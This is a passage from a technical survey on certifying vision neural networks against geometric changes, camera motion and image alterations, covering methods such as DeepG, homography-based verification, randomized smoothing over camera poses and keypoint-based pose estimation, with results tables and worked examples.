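A $\delta$ of 0.5 means half a standard deviation of the generator's own variation, which differs from image to image, so these sizes have no physical unit such as metres of visibility. Even a single normally distributed number falls within half a standard deviation of its mean only 38% of the time, so the certificates cover a fairly small central part of what the generator can produce, and the fog result is weak even within that part.

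Luo and colleagues object that such results depend on the generator and that engineers cannot easily control what it changes. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but point out that a person can inspect each counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when a proof fails, because a successful proof produces no image to inspect. A proof is also more likely to succeed if the generator never learned to produce difficult conditions such as thick fog.

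Standard practice has only partly adopted such sets. The traffic-sign problems in the 2026 verification competition still used $L_\infty$ noise, but Ladner and colleagues describe another set of problems in which a generator network produces an image of a vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the vehicle's distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must prove that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. However, the two networks were trained together, so the proof could succeed even if the image differs from what a real camera would show at that distance.

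## Certifying against rotation, scaling and camera movement

When a camera tilts on its mount, or a detector draws its box slightly too large, the content of the image moves, whereas fog and low light change pixel values but leave every object in place. If a sharp edge between black and white shifts by even one pixel, the pixels along it go from 0 to 1, and an $L_\infty$ ball large enough to include that shift includes every possible image. Verifiers therefore describe the movement itself, by an angle, a scale or a distance.

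### How a rotated image gets its pixel values

Software that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel $(i,j)$ of the new image, it calculates which point of the original lands there. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the four nearest ones, giving more weight to the closer ones. This is bilinear interpolation. If $T_\kappa$ is the transformation with parameter $\kappa$ and $x_{k,l}$ are the original pixel values, the new value is

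$$G_{i,j}(\kappa) = I\big(T_\kappa^{-1}(i,j)\big), \qquad I(u,v) = \sum_{k,l} x_{k,l}\,\max(0, 1-|u-k|)\,\max(0, 1-|v-l|).$$

With positions measured from the centre of the image, the backward steps are:

| Transformation | Point of the original that lands at $(i,j)$ |
|---|---|
| Rotation by $\theta$ | $(i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta,\; -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta)$ |
| Translation by $(a,b)$ | $(i-a,\; j-b)$ |
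| Scaling by $\lambda$ | $(i/\lambda,\; j/\lambda)$ |
| Shearing by $m$ | $(i - mj,\; j)$ |

The engineer chooses a range for each parameter, and the perturbation set contains every image produced by values within those ranges. For example, if the image can be rotated by up to 2° and sheared by up to 2%, the possible pairs of parameter values form a rectangle.

As the parameter changes, the sampled point travels across the original image, and the pixel's value rises and falls with whatever the point passes. Suppose a shift $s$ from 0 to 2 takes it past three neighbours with brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The value is $0.2 + 0.6s$ up to $s = 1$ and $1.4 - 0.6s$ after that. A constant upper bound of 0.8 is exact in the middle but too high by 0.6 at both ends. A single sloping line is no better on average, because it must also reach at least 0.8 in the middle. Two lines are exact if the verifier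 always uses the lower one:

$$\min(0.2 + 0.6s,\; 1.4 - 0.6s).$$

Extra lines do not improve the lower bound. The largest of several lines is a curve that can only bend upwards, so if it is at most 0.2 at both ends, it is at most 0.2 in the middle too. At $s = 1$ the verifier must therefore allow anything from 0.2 to 0.8, although the true value is 0.8. As with hue, splitting the range at the bend ($s = 1$) makes both bounds exact. In a real image no single split suits every pixel, and under rotation the curves are not straight between the bends.

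### Sampling, fitting and correcting

Earlier verifiers applied interval arithmetic to each step of this calculation, and the errors accumulated. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that treats the whole calculation from parameter to pixel value as one function and encloses it between two lines.

Their example is one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit as the digit rotates by an angle $\varphi$ from 0 to $\pi/4$ radians (45°). At five sampled angles between 0.1 and 0.7, the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. A linear program finds the line that stays at or below all five samples with the smallest average gap, which is $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because it gives 1.07 at $\varphi = 0$ and a pixel's value cannot exceed 1.

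DeepG then has to find out how far the line rises above the true curve anywhere in the range. More samples could always miss a dip between them, so it uses a limit $L$ on how fast the violation $f$ can change, called a Lipschitz constant. On an interval of width $w$ with centre $c$,

$$f(\varphi) \le f(c) + \tfrac{1}{2} L w.$$

If $L$ is 2 and the interval is 0.1 radians wide, the violation cannot exceed its value at the centre by more than 0.1. DeepG repeatedly splits the interval with the highest such bound until it has bounded the largest violation to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the largest violation lies between 0.08 and 0.10, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10. The resulting line, $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$, is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

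An existing verifier takes these lines as input. Because the same $\varphi$ appears in every pixel's bounds, the verifier keeps some of the information about how the pixels change together, which interval bounds lose.

On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images that the network classified correctly, compared with 7.1% for intervals. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, it certified 77.0% and intervals certified none. When scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness all varied at once, DeepG certified only 34.0% of the digits, although 100 random transformations of each image never caused an error. Many of the other digits are probably robust too, but the bounds were too loose to prove it.

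For a residual network of 312,000 units on CIFAR-10, DeepG also certified 91.1% of correctly classified images against rotations of up to 2°. The verifier took almost nine minutes per image, while computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds.

### More lines or more pieces

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds the curve with two lines on each side instead of one. The method divides the parameter range in two and fits a line to the samples in each part, but every line must still bound the samples from the whole range. A Lipschitz search then shifts the pair until it is sound.

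The evaluation used 50 MNIST images, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. For a small convolutional network, the share of images certified rose from 20% to 48% for rotation, from 18% to 50% for shearing, from 0% to 32% for translation and from 0% to 10% for scaling. The largest gains, 32 percentage points, match the paper's headline claim of "up to 32%" more resolved cases. For a two-layer network, the gains were between 0 and 6 points.

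The same tests suggest that a counterexample reported by the verifier may not be real. For the two-layer network under shearing, the verifier with single lines certified 20% of the images and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines it certified 26%. If both runs used the same 50 images, three of them had a reported counterexample and also a proof that none exists. Those counterexamples must have been images that satisfied the looser single-line bounds but that no shear can produce.

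For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, the certified share of correctly classified images rose from 54.2% with DeepG to 66.0%. Most of that gain came from a stronger verifier, since single lines with the same verifier reached 65.0%. All of these images are at most 32 by 32 pixels.

Cutting the parameter range into smaller pieces can help more than better-shaped bounds, as the single-pixel example suggests. It used to be too slow because every piece needs its own bounds and proof. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, made it much faster with a tool called Super-DeepG. The best line in DeepG's first step always touches at least one sample, since otherwise raising it slightly would narrow the gap. Super-DeepG therefore computes the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these,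 without a linear-programming solver. It also replaces the step-by-step Lipschitz search with a fixed grid. A graphics processor can do both for all pixels at once.

These are the results for MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way, as a share of the 98 test images that the network classified correctly:

| Method | Pieces | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 10 | 87.8% | 48 s |
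| Batten and colleagues | 10 | 92.9% | 28 s |
| DeepG | 60 | 100% | 211 s |
| Super-DeepG | 60 | 100% | 0.4 s |

The times come from different machines, and DeepG cannot use a graphics processor, so part of the 526-fold speedup is due to hardware. The speed still makes it feasible to certify larger images. For a TinyImageNet network with no special training against rotation, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, in under four seconds each. The smoothing method of Li and colleagues covers larger rotations of full-size photographs, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

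### Training against geometric changes

DeepG was far too slow for certified training, which needs new bounds for every batch of images. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) returned to interval bounds and made them very fast to compute. The transformation and the image size alone determine which original pixels contribute to each new pixel, and with what weights, so their verifier, FGV, calculates interval bounds on these weights once and reuses them for every image.

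During training, they pick a random parameter $\theta$ for each batch and minimise

$$w\,\ell\big(f(x_\theta),\, y\big) + (1-w)\,\ell\big(\hat f(x_{[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]}),\, y\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the transformed image $x_\theta$ with label $y$. The second uses the worst-case scores $\hat f$ over a small range of parameters around $\theta$, and $w$ sets the balance between the two.

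DeepG had certified about a third of the digits on the four-parameter MNIST task. The trained network was certified on 92.6%, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. For rotations of up to 10°, certified accuracy was about the same as DeepG's, but ordinary accuracy rose from 71.2% to 80.5%. The training and the verifier depend on each other. On a CIFAR-10 network without this training, FGV never certified more than 23% of images, however finely it divided the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

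Yang and colleagues also trained a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image of 66 by 200 pixels. They allowed rotations of up to 2° either way, roughly what happens when the camera rolls about its line of sight:

| Training | Average error | Average width of certified range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 180° |
| With dropout (a standard remedy for overfitting) | 4.85° | 178° |
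| With geometric bounds | 5.36° | 5.43° |

A width of 180° means that the proof rules out nothing. The certified range of the third network is narrow enough to be useful, and its average error is lower than with ordinary training. However, an average error of 5.36° is hardly small for steering. (Other researchers have used geometric transformations to verify a visual controller over many steps of driving.)

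### Why moving the camera is harder

Rotating or scaling an image moves every pixel by a rule that depends only on the pixel's position. When a camera moves through a street, near objects shift more than distant ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, give the projection equation. If the camera turns by a rotation $R$ and moves by $t$, a point $P$ in the scene appears at the image position $(u,v)$, where

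$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{D}\,K R^{-1}(P - t), \qquad D = (0,0,1)\,R^{-1}(P-t).$$

$K$ contains the focal length $f$, in pixels, and the image centre, and $D$ is the depth of the point as seen from the new position. If the camera moves sideways by $t_x$, the point shifts by $f\,t_x/Z$ pixels, where $Z$ is its depth.

If $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the camera moves 10 cm to the side, a sign 10 m away shifts by 10 pixels, and a wall behind it, 50 m from the camera, shifts by 2. A strip of wall 8 pixels wide comes into view along one edge of the sign. The original image does not record the strip's colours, so no set of images computed from that image alone can be guaranteed to include the right ones.

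Rotating the camera in place avoids both problems. With $t = 0$, doubling the distance to $P$ also doubles $D$, so the image position stays the same. Points on the same line of sight therefore move together at any distance, though new scenery still enters at the edge of the frame.

### Flat signs

A flat object such as a traffic sign or a road marking also avoids the depth problem, because a single plane fixes the depth of all its points. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this to certify against camera movement without a three-dimensional model. Two views of a plane are related by a 3 by 3 matrix called a homography,

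$$H = K\Big(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\Big)K^{-1},$$

where $R$ and $t$ convert positions from the first camera's coordinates to the second's, and $n$ and $d$ describe the plane's direction and distance. The new position of a pixel is a ratio of two expressions in the camera's movement, so it follows a curve. Where the denominator reaches zero, the position is undefined and the Lipschitz argument fails. For sideways turns this happened only beyond 72°, far outside the ranges they tested. They could therefore adapt the method of Batten and colleagues, with two splits per curve.

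They applied it to networks from the verification competition, using 100 images from each data set. The table gives the share certified:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Translation along $x$, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Translation along $y$, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
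| Translation along $z$, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues had to estimate a focal length for these images, so the values in degrees and metres are only approximate. Verifiers had already found counterexamples for the competition's sign networks under slight pixel noise, which makes the zeros for traffic signs less surprising. Some sign results are also undecided because 178 checks ran out of time. Filling the empty edges of the moved images with reflected content instead of black did not change the result.

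They also tested a classifier that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The network had not been trained for robustness, so these results are a baseline.

The homography is valid for the face of a sign but not for the wall behind it once the camera changes position. It also requires that nothing move in front of the sign. These conditions nearly hold for a tightly cropped sign but not for a full camera frame.

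### Voting over camera positions

For scenes with depth, Hu and colleagues model the surroundings as a detailed three-dimensional cloud of coloured points. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point that projects into it. This handles hidden surfaces correctly, but a pixel's colour can jump as the camera moves, so its rate of change has no limit $L$ for a method like DeepG to use.

They apply randomized smoothing to the camera's position instead. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over images rendered from 1,000 random positions near the original one. The usual smoothing formula then gives a radius in metres or degrees. For combined movements with rotation about a fixed axis, the vote is stable if

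$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\theta}{\sigma_\theta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{t_x}{\sigma_x}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{t_y}{\sigma_y}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{t_z}{\sigma_z}\Big)^2} < \frac{1}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The tests used MetaRoom, a simulated room of 3 by 3 m in which a camera looks at one of 20 household objects from 2.8 m away. Certified accuracy with a ResNet-50 network, at 99% confidence for each image, was as follows:

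| Camera movement | Range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | ±10 cm | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 96.7% |

Each row uses a network trained for that movement, so no single network has all six certificates. The movements are also small by driving standards. A car at 30 mph covers 10 cm in less than a hundredth of a second, so certificates of this size could cover vibration or a slightly misaligned camera, but not the car's movement from one frame to the next.

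The greater obstacle is that the car would have to take this vote while driving. It would need an accurate model of the street at that moment to produce images from many positions where its camera has never been. Hu and colleagues tried a vote over ten positions with a camera on a real robot arm, but did not compute certificates. Accuracy under small movements rose by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, and the largest gain amounts to about four of the 114 test positions.

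*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu et al., 2023) describes a later method that returns to adding noise to the pixels. The method divides the range of camera movement into equal intervals, renders one image for each, and bounds how much the image can change between them. The paper reports about 80% certified accuracy with only 30% of the rendered images. While the car is driving, the classifier labels noisy copies of an ordinary photograph, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A three-dimensional model is needed only to compute the certificate.

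Deterministic proofs also exist, but for far smaller movements. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) extends ordinary network verifiers to camera movement by dividing the range of movement very finely. The MetaRoom problems in the 2025 verification competition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, use images of 32 by 56 pixels and movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. Covering the ±10 cm of the smoothing experiment would take 10,000 such proofs for each image.

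### Bounding a rendered scene

A newer approach replaces the point cloud with Gaussian splats, which are soft, partly transparent blobs that software can fit to ordinary photographs of a place. Their colours blend smoothly, which suits verification better than points that jump between pixels. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes lower and upper limits for every pixel over a continuous range of camera poses. These limits enclose every image the camera could produce of the modelled scene from those poses, and can support a proof that, for example, no object comes into view while the camera pans through a given angle.

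Depth is again the difficulty, because rendering software sorts the splats by distance and blends them from front to back. Suppose a white splat and a black one each block 80% of the light from behind. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 if the white one is in front and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ if the black one is. If the camera's range of positions leaves the order uncertain, the bounds must allow for both values. A real scene has many overlapping splats, and merging all their possible orders makes the bounds far too wide. This is the main problem that *Abstract Rendering* has to overcome.

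Such a proof covers the splat model, which may differ from the real street. *QuantileGS* (2026) addresses part of this gap with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to set error limits that hold for a chosen share of new cases. One could widen the pixel limits by the estimated rendering error, but the combined guarantee would be statistical. If the limits held for 95% of pixels, a 1000 by 600 image would have about 30,000 pixels outside them. The calibration would also apply only to the scene as photographed, so it would not cover later changes, such as a van parked in front of the sign.

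## Certifying keypoint detectors and pose estimators

A car that follows or overtakes another vehicle needs that vehicle's position and orientation (its pose) as well as its type. The more common and accurate way to estimate pose from an image has two stages. A neural network first locates keypoints, such as a car's tail lights or an aeroplane's wing tips, and a geometric calculation then finds the pose that best matches their locations in the image. A certificate for the estimator has to account for how a change in the image affects both stages.

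### From heatmaps to a pose

For each keypoint, the network outputs a heatmap, a grid of scores that shows how likely the keypoint is to lie at each pixel. The software then either takes the pixel with the highest score or turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and averages the pixel positions, weighted by those probabilities.

The second stage, called Perspective-n-Point (PnP), also needs the keypoints' three-dimensional positions $p_k$ on the object, which come from a model of its shape. If the object has rotation $R$ and position $t$ relative to the camera, keypoint $k$ appears at the image position $v_k$ given by

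$$\lambda_k \begin{pmatrix} v_k \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = K(R\,p_k + t).$$

$K$ describes the camera, as in the equation for camera movement, and $\lambda_k$ is the depth of the point. Detected keypoints never fit any pose perfectly, so PnP picks the pose with the smallest total squared error:

$$(\hat R, \hat t) = \arg\min_{R,\,t} \sum_k \left\| K(R\,p_k + t) - \lambda_k \begin{pmatrix} v_k \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\|_2^2.$$

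Each term is the squared pixel distance between the detected keypoint and the predicted one, multiplied by the depth squared.

The same pixel error can matter a lot or very little, depending on its direction. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a car 30 m ahead, seen squarely from behind, has tail lights 1.8 m apart, which appear 60 pixels apart in the image. If the network places both lights one pixel too far to the right, the estimated position moves sideways by 3 cm. If it places them 61 pixels apart, the estimated distance falls by about half a metre.

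### Turning pose limits into pixel limits

A network verifier checks conditions on the network's outputs, which here are heatmaps, but engineers state the requirement in degrees and metres. Luo and colleagues connect the two in three steps.

They first linearize PnP. Let $G(\xi, v)$ be the PnP objective, with six pose values in $\xi$ and all the keypoint coordinates in $v$. At the best pose, the derivative $G_\xi$ is zero. If the keypoints move by a small $\delta v$, the best pose moves by whatever $\delta\xi$ keeps this derivative at zero. To first order,

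$$G_{\xi\xi}\,\delta\xi + G_{\xi v}\,\delta v = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\xi = J\,\delta v \quad \text{with} \quad J = -G_{\xi\xi}^{-1} G_{\xi v}.$$

This is a standard sensitivity analysis. With 23 keypoints, $J$ has 6 rows and 46 columns, and each entry is the change in one pose value caused by a one-pixel error in one keypoint coordinate.

The second step gives every keypoint coordinate its own limit. Suppose coordinate $i$ may be wrong by up to $d_i$ pixels either way, and pose value $j$ by up to $b_j$. The worst case is that all the keypoint errors push the pose value in the same direction, so the limits must satisfy

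$$\kappa \sum_i |J_{ji}|\, d_i \le b_j \quad \text{for all six pose values.}$$

Setting the safety factor $\kappa$ above 1 shrinks the pixel limits to compensate for linearization error. Many sets of limits satisfy these conditions, so Luo and colleagues choose the whole-number limits that maximise a weighted sum of two terms: the product of all the $d_i$, and the smallest $d_i$. This gives larger limits to coordinates with little influence on the pose, while avoiding near-zero limits where possible.

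Average pooling then turns each limit into a classification problem. If a keypoint may be wrong by up to 2 pixels in each direction, the method divides its heatmap into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with one patch centred on the true position, and averages the scores in each patch. It treats the patches as classes, so the verifier has to prove that the central patch has the highest average for every image in the perturbation set. On a 64 by 64 heatmap, this cuts the number of classes from 4,096 to about 170. Pooling also removes the softmax, which is hard to bound because it contains exponentials.

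The pooled check is equivalent to the original condition only if each heatmap is symmetric around a single peak. Take one row of nine pixels, with the true keypoint in the middle and a limit of one pixel, so that each patch is three pixels wide:

$$0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\;|\;\; 5 \;\; 5 \;\; 5 \;\;|\;\; 9 \;\; 0 \;\; 0$$

The central patch has the higher average, 5 against 3, but the highest single score is two pixels from the true position, so the check would pass even though the keypoint is outside its limit. Luo and colleagues measured the symmetry of heatmaps for 3,000 original and 4,000 altered images and found mostly single peaks with little skew. This makes the assumption plausible for typical images but does not establish it for every image in a perturbation set. For example, an object that covers a keypoint might produce a second peak.

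### The parked-aircraft experiment

The test set has 7,320 images of aeroplanes parked at airports, seen from above. Each image is 1920 by 1200 pixels, and the verification used 200 of them chosen at random. The main network has five convolutional and five deconvolutional layers, about 657,000 parameters and an input of 64 by 64 pixels. If the software shrinks the whole image to this size, each heatmap pixel covers 30 by about 19 pixels of the original.

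That may be one reason for the generous tolerances. At a tolerance factor of 1, each angle may be wrong by up to 10° and the position by up to 4, 4 and 20 m along its three axes. The 20 m limit applies to the distance from the camera, which is the hardest to estimate, as with the tail lights. The tolerance factor multiplies all six limits, so a factor of 1.5 allows 15° and 6, 6 and 30 m.

Each perturbation set was a convex hull of images. In the occlusion tests, the pasted people and vehicles were either beside the aircraft or overlapping it. Brightness varied by up to 1 or 2 levels out of 255, and contrast by up to 0.05%, 0.5% or 1%. These are the results without a safety margin ($\kappa = 1$), using a branch-and-bound verifier:

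| Perturbation set | Verified, factor 1 | Verified, factor 1.5 | Average time, factor 1 | Average time, factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, object beside aircraft | 55.0% | 88.5% | 38 s | 12 s |
| Four images, object beside aircraft | 55.3% | 85.5% | 73 s | 23 s |
| Two images, object overlapping | 42.2% | 74.1% | 82 s | 31 s |
| Four images, object overlapping | 28.0% | 50.4% | 109 s | 60 s |
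| Brightness, up to 2 levels | 56.0% | 88.5% | 223 s | 65 s |
| Contrast, up to 1% | 56.0% | 87.4% | 176 s | 49 s |

At a factor of 1, the verified rate barely depends on the image change unless an object overlaps the aircraft. Even for contrast changes of 0.05%, which alter no pixel by more than about an eighth of a brightness level, the rate was only 57.0%. The size of the change therefore cannot explain why most of these proofs fail. A likelier cause is the separate pixel limits, which some images probably exceed before they are altered.

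Adding a safety margin of $\kappa = 1.5$ cut the rate for four images with an object beside the aircraft from 55.3% to 16.7% with the pose limits at a factor of 1. With the pose limits at a factor of 1.5, the rate was 53.1%, close to the original 55.3%, because scaling $\kappa$ and the pose limits equally leaves the pixel limits unchanged. The engineer can therefore use the same proof to claim a limit of 10° with no allowance for the linearization, or 15° with some.

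To find out how much allowance is needed, Luo and colleagues moved all the keypoints to their limits at once, in random directions, and ran the real PnP calculation, repeating this 5,000 times for each of 3,000 images. At a factor of 1.5 without a margin, 0.34% of the resulting poses broke the pose limits. With $\kappa = 1.5$, only about 0.01% did. However, the test is mild. The 46 coordinates allow $2^{46}$ combinations of directions, about 70 trillion. In a random combination most of the errors cancel, and the dangerous combinations are the few in which they all add up.

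The method also scaled to ResNet-18, which has about 12 million parameters and takes an input of 256 by 256 pixels. The altered images contained a 3 by 3 square of random pixels. At a factor of 1.5, the verified rate was 93.5% with the squares away from the aircraft and 94.0% with them centred on keypoints. The average time rose from just over 5 minutes to 26 minutes. These rates do not mean that ResNet-18 is more robust than the smaller network, because a square that small is a far easier test than a pasted vehicle.

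Earlier work had verified networks about a tenth of this size. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that a landing aircraft uses to estimate its own pose. According to Luo and colleagues, that work verified the keypoints under very slight image changes and did not examine PnP.

### Checking the keypoints together

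Separate limits are wasteful because keypoint errors often cancel. Suppose a pose depends on only two keypoint coordinates, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the requirement is

$$|0.5\,e_1 + 0.5\,e_2| \le 2.$$

If the two errors can add up to at most 4 pixels in either direction, equal separate limits can allow only 2 pixels each. Errors of 3 and −3 break both limits, even though they cancel and leave the pose exactly right. If each error is a whole number of pixels between −10 and 10, the separate limits accept 25 combinations, while the requirement on the sum accepts 169.

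With 46 coordinates, the waste is much greater. Luo and colleagues drew random pose errors within the tolerances and calculated the corresponding keypoint errors. At a factor of 1 without a margin, only about 31 in a million samples stayed within the separate limits.

Luo and Liu therefore check all the keypoints jointly. They first compute a set that contains every group of heatmaps the network can produce from the perturbation set:

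$$Z = C + \sum_m a_m G_m, \qquad -1 \le a_m \le 1.$$

$C$ and each $G_m$ cover all 23 heatmaps, so the same coefficients $a_m$ apply to every keypoint. A mixed-integer program then searches for a counterexample, which consists of coefficient values and one pixel per keypoint such that the pixels together break a pose limit. Each chosen pixel must also score at least as high as every pixel that its keypoint could occupy in some acceptable combination. If no solution exists, no image in the perturbation set can move the keypoints outside the pose limits.

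In the two-keypoint example, the program searches for whole-number errors that add up to at least 5 or at most −5. Suppose the first keypoint can have an error of 3 only when a coefficient $a$ is above 0.5, and the second can have an error of 3 only when $a$ is below −0.5. Each error is otherwise zero. Checking each keypoint separately against a limit of 2 rejects both. The joint program finds that the two errors of 3 can never occur together, so the pose error is at most 1.5 and the image is certified.

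Such a program needs a binary variable for every pixel of every heatmap, more than 94,000 in all. But most pixels can never be their heatmap's maximum, because some other pixel always scores higher. Removing their variables left an average of about 46 for four images with objects beside the aircraft at a factor of 0.5, and about 1,030 when the objects overlapped it.

The following table compares the two methods on hulls with four altered images. The testing column shows the images for which all 100 random samples from the hull met the keypoint limits.

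| Factor | Pose limits | Beside: testing | Beside: joint | Beside: separate | Overlapping: joint | Overlapping: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10°; 4, 4, 20 m | 100% | 97.0% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.5 | 5°; 2, 2, 10 m | 100% | 98.0% | 0% | 46.8% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2°; 0.8, 0.8, 4 m | 99.5% | 62.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1°; 0.4, 0.4, 2 m | 90.7% | 7.2% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

At a factor of 0.5, the joint method certified 194 of 198 images with objects beside the aircraft, and the separate method certified none. This is strong evidence that the network was already robust and that the separate limits caused the failures to certify.

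Certification is harder when objects overlap the aircraft. At the same factor, the joint rate fell from 93.3% with one altered image to 46.8% with four, although every image passed the random tests. Objects on the aircraft change the heatmaps more, so the computed set is larger and includes more heatmaps that no real image would produce. The average time with four overlapping objects was also about four minutes, compared with 78 seconds for the separate method.

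At a factor of 0.1, 88 of 97 images passed testing, and the joint method certified 7. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to the oversized set of heatmaps. Some of the gap could be real failures that 100 random samples missed, since random averages rarely land near the corners of a hull, where the objects are most solid. The network met the limits on only these 97 of the 200 unaltered photographs, so the proofs cover 3.5% of the full set.

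### Proved keypoints, approximate poses

The joint method looks for the highest pixel directly, which removes one of the earlier work's two weak points, its assumption about symmetric heatmaps. The soundness proof covers any detector that picks the highest pixel, but not one that averages positions over the heatmap.

However, the proof covers only the keypoints. The joint limits still come from the linear formula $\delta\xi = J\,\delta v$, so the pose error bounds of 5° and 2, 2 and 10 m remain approximate. The approximation may matter more here than with separate limits. Suppose the true pose error in the two-keypoint example has a small extra term, $0.01(e_1^2 + e_2^2)$. For errors of 2 and 2, this adds 0.08, which a modest safety margin would cover. But the joint limits also allow errors of 12 and −12, for which the extra term is 2.88, enough on its own to break the requirement. The random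 tests of PnP in the 2024 work cannot rule this out, because they used only keypoints within the separate limits.

### Pose sets from calibration images

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) avoids the linearization, but its guarantee is statistical because its error bounds come from conformal prediction.

The method scores each held-out calibration image by multiplying each keypoint's pixel error by the height of its heatmap peak and taking the largest product. Confident errors therefore produce high scores. With 200 calibration images and a target probability of 90%, the threshold is the 20th-largest score. For a new image, the method draws a circle around each detected keypoint, with a radius equal to the threshold divided by the peak height. If the threshold is 0.6, a peak of 0.1 gives a radius of 6 pixels and a peak of 0.02 gives 30. With a probability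 of at least 90%, all the true keypoints lie inside their circles.

Yang and Pavone then consider every pose that would place all the keypoints inside the circles. Each circle becomes a quadratic inequality in the entries of $R$ and $t$, with no approximation, so this set contains the true pose exactly when the circles contain the true keypoints. The set's shape makes it hard to compute the largest distance from an estimated pose to any pose in the set, so they bound it by solving a convex relaxation, which can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. Each bound took about 8 seconds to compute.

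The geometric step does not require the circles to come from statistics. In principle, it could use proved limits on the keypoints instead, which would give a deterministic bound on the pose and close the gap that Luo and Liu leave open.

On photographs of eight small objects on a table, the sets contained the true pose in about 90% of images, which was the target. The 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images, which pulls the result towards the target. Some of the rotation bounds were 180°, which is too loose to rule out any rotation. For one object, an egg box, coverage was about the same as for the other objects, but the average of sampled poses almost never passed a standard accuracy test.

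The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 200 images, the coverage will usually be between 86% and 94%. The guarantee requires calibration and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Yang and Pavone point out that this typically fails when the calibration images are frames of a single video, since neighbouring frames resemble each other. A manufacturer would therefore need images from many separate drives.

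### Certifying each estimate as it is made

Several researchers have tried to certify each estimate while the vehicle is moving, instead of certifying test images in advance. Luo and colleagues describe a method by Talak, Peng and Carlone (2023) that corrects the detected keypoints and certifies the resulting pose. It works on three-dimensional point clouds, not camera images. Shi and colleagues later combined the correction with a self-training method for several estimators.

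In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) apply a method from satellite navigation to camera images. Their estimator finds keypoints on a runway, solves PnP to estimate the pose, and checks how well the keypoints fit it. Four runway corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six pose values, so a misplaced corner often causes a poor fit.

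Some errors, however, fit a wrong pose perfectly, so no check of the fit can detect them. For example, if the network places both tail lights of the car ahead 5 pixels too far to the right, the result looks exactly like a car 15 cm further right. The method therefore assumes a list of possible faults, each with a probability, and computes a protection level, which is an error bound that holds with a specified probability even if a fault on the list goes undetected. When the protection level exceeds the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. This is more useful in operation than a verified rate because it identifies which estimates to trust. But the guarantee depends on the list of faults and on the assumption that ordinary keypoint errors are Gaussian, and the calculation again linearizes the camera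 geometry.

### Traffic signs, cars and pedestrians

The nearest road examples use signs, whose exact shape is known. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, describe a stop sign as eight flat polygons and calculate the black-and-white image that a camera would record from any pose. They train a network to recover the pose and test it on a grid of poses. The certified error bound is

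$$\epsilon_{bound} = (\eta + \delta)(L_1 L_2 + 1) + \epsilon.$$

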